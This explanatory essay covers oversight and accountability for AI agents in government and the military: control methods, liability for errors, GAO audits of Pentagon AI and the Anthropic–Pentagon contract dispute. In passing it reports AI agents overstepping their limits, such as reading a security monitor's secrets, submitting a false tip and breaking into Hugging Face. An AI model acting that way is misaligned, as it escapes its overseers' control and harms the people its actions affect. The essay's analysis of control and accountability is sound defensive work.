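Sahoo also recognises that an enemy could lower the score on purpose. False sensor data might take few resources to produce and could force a whole group of drones to do less. The most practical part of the proposal is to send agents small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary orders and check whether they comply. This can be done without the score. A benefits department could do the same by telling its agent to skip one named case and checking whether it does.

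### Simpler means

Four older methods provide much of this protection without a composite score. Ordinary software can enforce all of them, so they do not rely on the agent to cooperate.

| Method | Does someone have to notice a problem first? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Yes | The agent may have others, or be able to create them |
| Time limits | No | They can interrupt a job halfway |
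| Staged changes | Yes, but while the harm is still small | They delay good changes and can miss rare faults |
| Approval before irreversible steps | No | Reviewers make mistakes, and someone must know which steps are irreversible |

Revoking an agent's credentials is quick, but it can leave other secrets the agent has read still valid. Axios reports that the agents at OpenAI had read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security monitoring tool. After such an incident, a department would have to replace every secret the agent could have read, not only those it was given. Least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task requires, reduces the number of secrets to replace.

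A credential that expires after an hour limits how long an unnoticed fault can continue. It would not have prevented the Philadelphia tip, because submitting a form takes only moments. When the time is up, the software should refuse to start new items but let the agent finish the current one, to avoid a half-finished payment run. Someone then has to decide whether to renew the credential, and that decision can become a formality, as any other approval can.

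With staged changes, an agent might patch 100 of a department's 10,000 laptops and wait a day before continuing. If the patch crashes every laptop it is installed on and each repair takes 15 minutes, staff face 25 hours of work instead of 2,500. But the other 9,900 laptops stay unpatched for another day, which may be too long during an attack. A small first batch, like a small spot check, will also usually miss rare errors.

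Approval before irreversible steps is the only one of the four methods that can prevent a single grave action. Reviewers will still approve some unsafe requests, as they did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, and the method depends on how the rule defines irreversible steps. Anthropic's ban on "destructive" submissions did not clearly cover a false tip, because sending one destroys nothing. It is safer to list what an agent may send outside the organisation and require approval for everything else. That rule would have held the Philadelphia form for approval, though it would also give reviewers more requests to read.

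A delay can reduce that burden by giving staff time to cancel some steps before they become irreversible. For example, a department can hold an agent's letters overnight or date its payments for the next day. A military command can seldom delay a strike on a moving target this way, and nobody can undo a strike, so a person has to approve it beforehand.

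## Who is answerable, and who does the checking

When an agent does irreversible harm, asking who is answerable can mean any of four things. Legal liability determines who has to pay compensation or face punishment. Command responsibility makes a military commander criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A duty to give reasons requires an official to explain a decision to the person it affects. Blame comes from colleagues, journalists and the public, with or without a formal procedure.

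### A payment to the wrong firm

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a chain of agents that makes a wrong payment. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third acts on the result. It is hard to establish which agent or design choice caused the error, because each agent has a limited job, the logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque. The agencies advise organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, but they do not say who should answer for this payment.

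Suppose a British department owes a builder £48,000. The planning agent asks for the builder's bank details, the retrieval agent returns the details of a firm with a nearly identical name, and the third agent prepares the payment. A finance officer approves it in a batch of 60 payments.

The department still owes the builder £48,000. The other firm normally has to return money it received by mistake, but if it has gone bankrupt, the department may try to recover the loss from the company that supplied the agents. Software contracts often cap such claims. With a cap of £15,000, even a successful claim would leave the department £33,000 short. The company that developed the underlying model may have no contract with the department, and English law rarely allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss against such a company.

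The finance officer would probably not have to pay anything. American rules are stricter and make officials who certify federal payments personally liable for improper ones. These officials can obtain relief if they relied on official records and could not have found the mistake with reasonable diligence. It is unclear what reasonable diligence means when an agent wrote the records, since the officer would be checking the agent's work against other work by the same agent.

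Command responsibility does not apply to a mistaken payment, and it is hard to apply to agents even in war, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which software cannot do. A commander who orders an unlawful strike on an agent's advice can be directly responsible, but an honest mistake about who is in a house is usually not a war crime. In a looser sense, commanders answer for whatever their units do. The White House presumably meant this in June when it kept them accountable for their use of AI.

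An auditor will also want reasons for the payment. "The system returned that account" explains how the payment happened but does not justify it. "The account belongs to the firm named in the contract" would be a proper reason, and someone could check whether it is true. An official can therefore give reasons for a decision without knowing what the model calculated, provided they have checked those reasons and are prepared to defend them. Such reasons matter more when an official refuses a benefit, because the claimant needs something definite to challenge.

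| | What they controlled | Who bears the loss | Can they give reasons? | Likely blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance officer | One approval in a batch of 60 | Rarely the officer in Britain | Only if they checked the account | High |
| System owner in the department | Whether to use agents, their permissions and the approval points | The department, at first | For the design, but not for this payment | Low, unless someone investigates |
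| Software supplier | How the agents share results and what they log | The supplier, up to the cap | Only if the logs are complete | Moderate |
| Model developer | How often the model confuses similar names | Rarely the developer | No | Low |

The system owner had the most control over whether such a mistake could happen, but the finance officer's name is on the approval.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

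In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The designers of such a machine cannot foresee everything it will do, and its operators cannot control each action. The machine cannot be responsible either, since punishing it would be meaningless and it has no money to pay compensation. The machine can therefore cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

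The argument depends on how precisely someone must foresee the harm. Nobody in the department foresaw that the agent would confuse these two firms, but anyone who lets software pay suppliers can foresee that it will sometimes pay the wrong one. That general foresight is normally enough to make someone responsible, just as the owner of a dog known to bite is responsible without having predicted whom it would bite. The law can also impose liability without any foresight. Employers generally have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, even if they did nothing wrong themselves, and a legislature could apply the same rule to organisations that use agents. Compensation is therefore the easiest part of the gap to close.

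The gap in responsibility is harder to close in criminal law, which usually requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. It is also more plausible when agents do something very unusual, as when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble. Organisations can also produce such a gap without agents. The Pentagon disciplined nobody over the 2021 Kabul strike, a mistake to which many people had each contributed a little.

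Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite outcome, in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. A light on their panel had gone out, and they took this to mean that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, which was stuck open. An officer who reads "amendment checked" in an agent's note is in much the same position, because the note doesn't show that the agent checked anything.

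People in this position are sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone instead of the road. Federal investigators treated the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver had some control, but much less than the difference in punishment suggests.

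For AI agents in government, the crumple zone seems the more likely danger. Most of their mistakes will be of foreseeable kinds, so somebody will usually be responsible. But it takes a long investigation to show that a system owner chose bad approval points, whereas anyone with the log can quickly see who clicked "approve". A department that relies on approvals also knows, or should know, that automation bias will lead its reviewers to miss some errors.

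### Naming someone in advance

One reply to both worries is to name an accountable person before the agent starts work, as Australian and Canadian guidance recommends. An auditor then knows whom to contact, and the named person has a reason to ask awkward questions while there is still time to change the design. They can be answerable for mistakes they did not foresee, because they knowingly accepted the risk of mistakes of that kind. If they also decided whether to use the agent, they had the control that is missing according to the gap argument.

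Naming an accountable official works only if that person can delay the system's introduction. Suppose a ministry announces that agents will prepare all its payments from 1 April and makes its head of payments accountable. In February, a trial shows that the agents choose the wrong firm about once in 5,000 payments. The ministry makes 200,000 payments a year, so she can expect about 40 mistakes a year, and she asks for a delay until the software can compare company registration numbers. If the minister's office can overrule her and still hold her accountable, she would take the blame for mistakes she tried to prevent.

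A simple remedy is to require anyone who overrules the accountable person to sign in her place, so that responsibility moves to someone who had the power to refuse. The accountable person also needs the power to suspend the agents later, access to their logs and money for checks, because a system that was acceptable at first may not be after the supplier changes the model.

The pressure to deploy AI at the Pentagon comes from the top. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The CDAO has principal responsibility for developing and deploying AI, and it also oversees its responsible use. It reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to Emil Michael, the under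 secretary for research and engineering, who has been one of the department's most prominent promoters of AI. An official there who wanted to refuse a deployment would probably have to persuade people whose main task is to speed it up.

### Ten Pentagon projects

The most detailed public evidence on the Pentagon's own checks is *Artificial Intelligence*, which GAO, Congress's audit office, published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and three agencies, one each for military intelligence, maps and satellite imagery, and threats from weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

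GAO compared 10 Pentagon AI use cases with six tenets that the Pentagon adopted in 2021 to put its ethical principles into practice. The tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not.

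All ten, however, had taken at least one step on governance. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but only seven had done the same for oversight activities, so at least two had begun setting up a body without beginning to define its work.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring. Being early is a weaker excuse for having no matching requirements, since projects normally set requirements near the beginning, when they are easiest to change. The four projects that had identified no operational risks are also worrying. It is hard to think of a military AI system without any, so the teams had either not looked for them yet or not recorded what they found.

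GAO acknowledges that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO also collected the survey answers between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil, Agent Designer or Agent Network existed, although it updated its project summaries to March 2026. The components may therefore do more now than the results show, or the Pentagon may have carried the same habits into a much larger programme.

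GAO's findings about the central organisation do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum in which the components coordinate this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped them solve problems they met during the gap. The survey took place almost entirely during that gap, so respondents answered questions about shared principles while the forum for discussing them was not meeting. The council has since resumed, but Bot Mutiny reports that it had no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and that GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

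The Responsible AI Division, which supports this work, was allowed from 2023 to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. If the three staff divided the 378 known uses equally, each person could spend less than two working days a year on each use. The components carry out the policy themselves, so the division is not supposed to review every project. But the components told GAO they needed more access to people who understood the policy, and three people cannot advise them all in any depth. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

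More staff would not solve two of the problems that the components raised. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where some of the most serious decisions are made. The Air Force said that it could not see enough of the data, algorithms or other characteristics of its suppliers' proprietary models, which means that anyone accountable for such a model would have to vouch for something they cannot fully examine.

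GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October. NPR asked the department for a date but received no reply. Eight days is too short to judge, but the department's record is not encouraging. In September 2025, GAO was still waiting for news of an earlier recommendation to define and identify the Pentagon's AI workforce. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out such earlier recommendations.

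Project staff can also ignore the tenets without breaking any rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction, although the department had signalled that staff should follow them. GAO can report when staff ignore them but cannot stop the project.

### Fewer weapons testers

The Pentagon has also cut back the office that checks whether new weapons work. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in combat or in tests. The office oversees realistic trials and reports to the defence secretary and Congress, so it does not depend on the weapon's developers.

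In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and any functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows its authorised civilian posts falling from 89 in May to 30 in June, then recovering to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts, nearly six immediately afterwards and just under four by January. The average workload had eased by then partly because the office was overseeing a third fewer programmes than in 2024.

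The team that assesses cyber security, which matters for protecting military agents from attack, fell from ten posts to five but was back to nine by January, while the land warfare team had only five of its original 19. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

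The Pentagon argued that the testing office duplicated other work. In a May 2025 memo, it estimated savings of more than $300 million a year, and GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. But in an August 2026 letter, members of Congress complained that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also wrote that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Outsiders need those reports to tell whether the remaining staff are finding fewer faults because weapons have improved or because fewer people are looking.

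Agents may fall outside this office's oversight anyway, because it concentrates on major weapons programmes, whereas a command can buy or build an agent in weeks. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes. Some of the office's staff feared that the armed forces could use such routes to avoid testing.

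### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can also act as a check by refusing to sell a model for certain uses. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under looser terms than those for ordinary customers. The terms allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

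These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its model. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read them. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak or a news report. The limits therefore depended almost entirely on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them.

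In the autumn of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

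Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

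The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. After the talks failed, the department also argued on security grounds that Anthropic had become hostile in public and that it could no longer trust the company to protect the integrity of its models. Its concern was that a supplier that objected to a military operation might alter its model to interfere.

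Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the company was a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

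### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a supply chain risk under the law at issue in that case. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it was undisputed that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the Pentagon installed it. The judge noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the same company as essential to national security. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

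On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a risk covered by that law. It also found no breach of the Constitution and regarded weighing the risks of new technology as part of the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

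The two decisions are partly compatible, because the 2018 law lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, while the boycott that Judge Lin rejected went much further. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motives and on whether it treated the company fairly. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicts that the full court will agree, because the circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

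The rulings concern how far the government may go against a company that insists on limits like Anthropic's. Neither court had to decide whether those limits were wise.

### Company or government

The case for leaving such limits to an elected government is strong. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public cannot vote out a company's management. A company may also change its limits when its owners or finances change. If five suppliers each set different limits, a command that combined their models would have to follow all five sets. The terms could also be unclear when a decision is urgent. If one agent finds a missile launcher, another recommends a strike, and an officer has a minute to approve it, the officer may not know whether Anthropic would call that lethal autonomous warfare and would have no time to ask the company.

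But "all lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The Pentagon writes some of the relevant rules itself, including its directive on autonomous weapons, and can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. Where no law covers a new kind of surveillance, any use the technology allows may be lawful. The government's internal checks are also short of staff, as GAO found. And the developer often knows better than its customer how a model fails, so it isn't interfering in the customer's business when it warns of the model's limits.

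A supplier that could switch off a model during an operation would have a veto over military decisions, and the government is right to prevent that. Anthropic had no such power. It was declining in advance to sell its product for two purposes, as companies often do, and the Pentagon's obvious remedy was to buy from someone else. Punishing the refusal as well makes other suppliers less likely to give the government warnings it needs about what their models cannot safely do.

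A supplier's limits on use are a weak check even if the supplier isn't punished for them. They affect what the Pentagon does only if other suppliers impose the same limits or have much worse models. Google's Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT are all available on GenAI.mil, so one supplier's refusal mainly changes which model the Pentagon uses. Suppliers also earn money from each use they permit, which makes them unreliable at protecting the public interest.

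Congress should therefore set the limits on surveillance and lethal force, through laws that bind every supplier and every command equally. Until then, a company's refusal to sell is a reasonable stopgap, and its objections give legislators useful evidence about what the law should cover.
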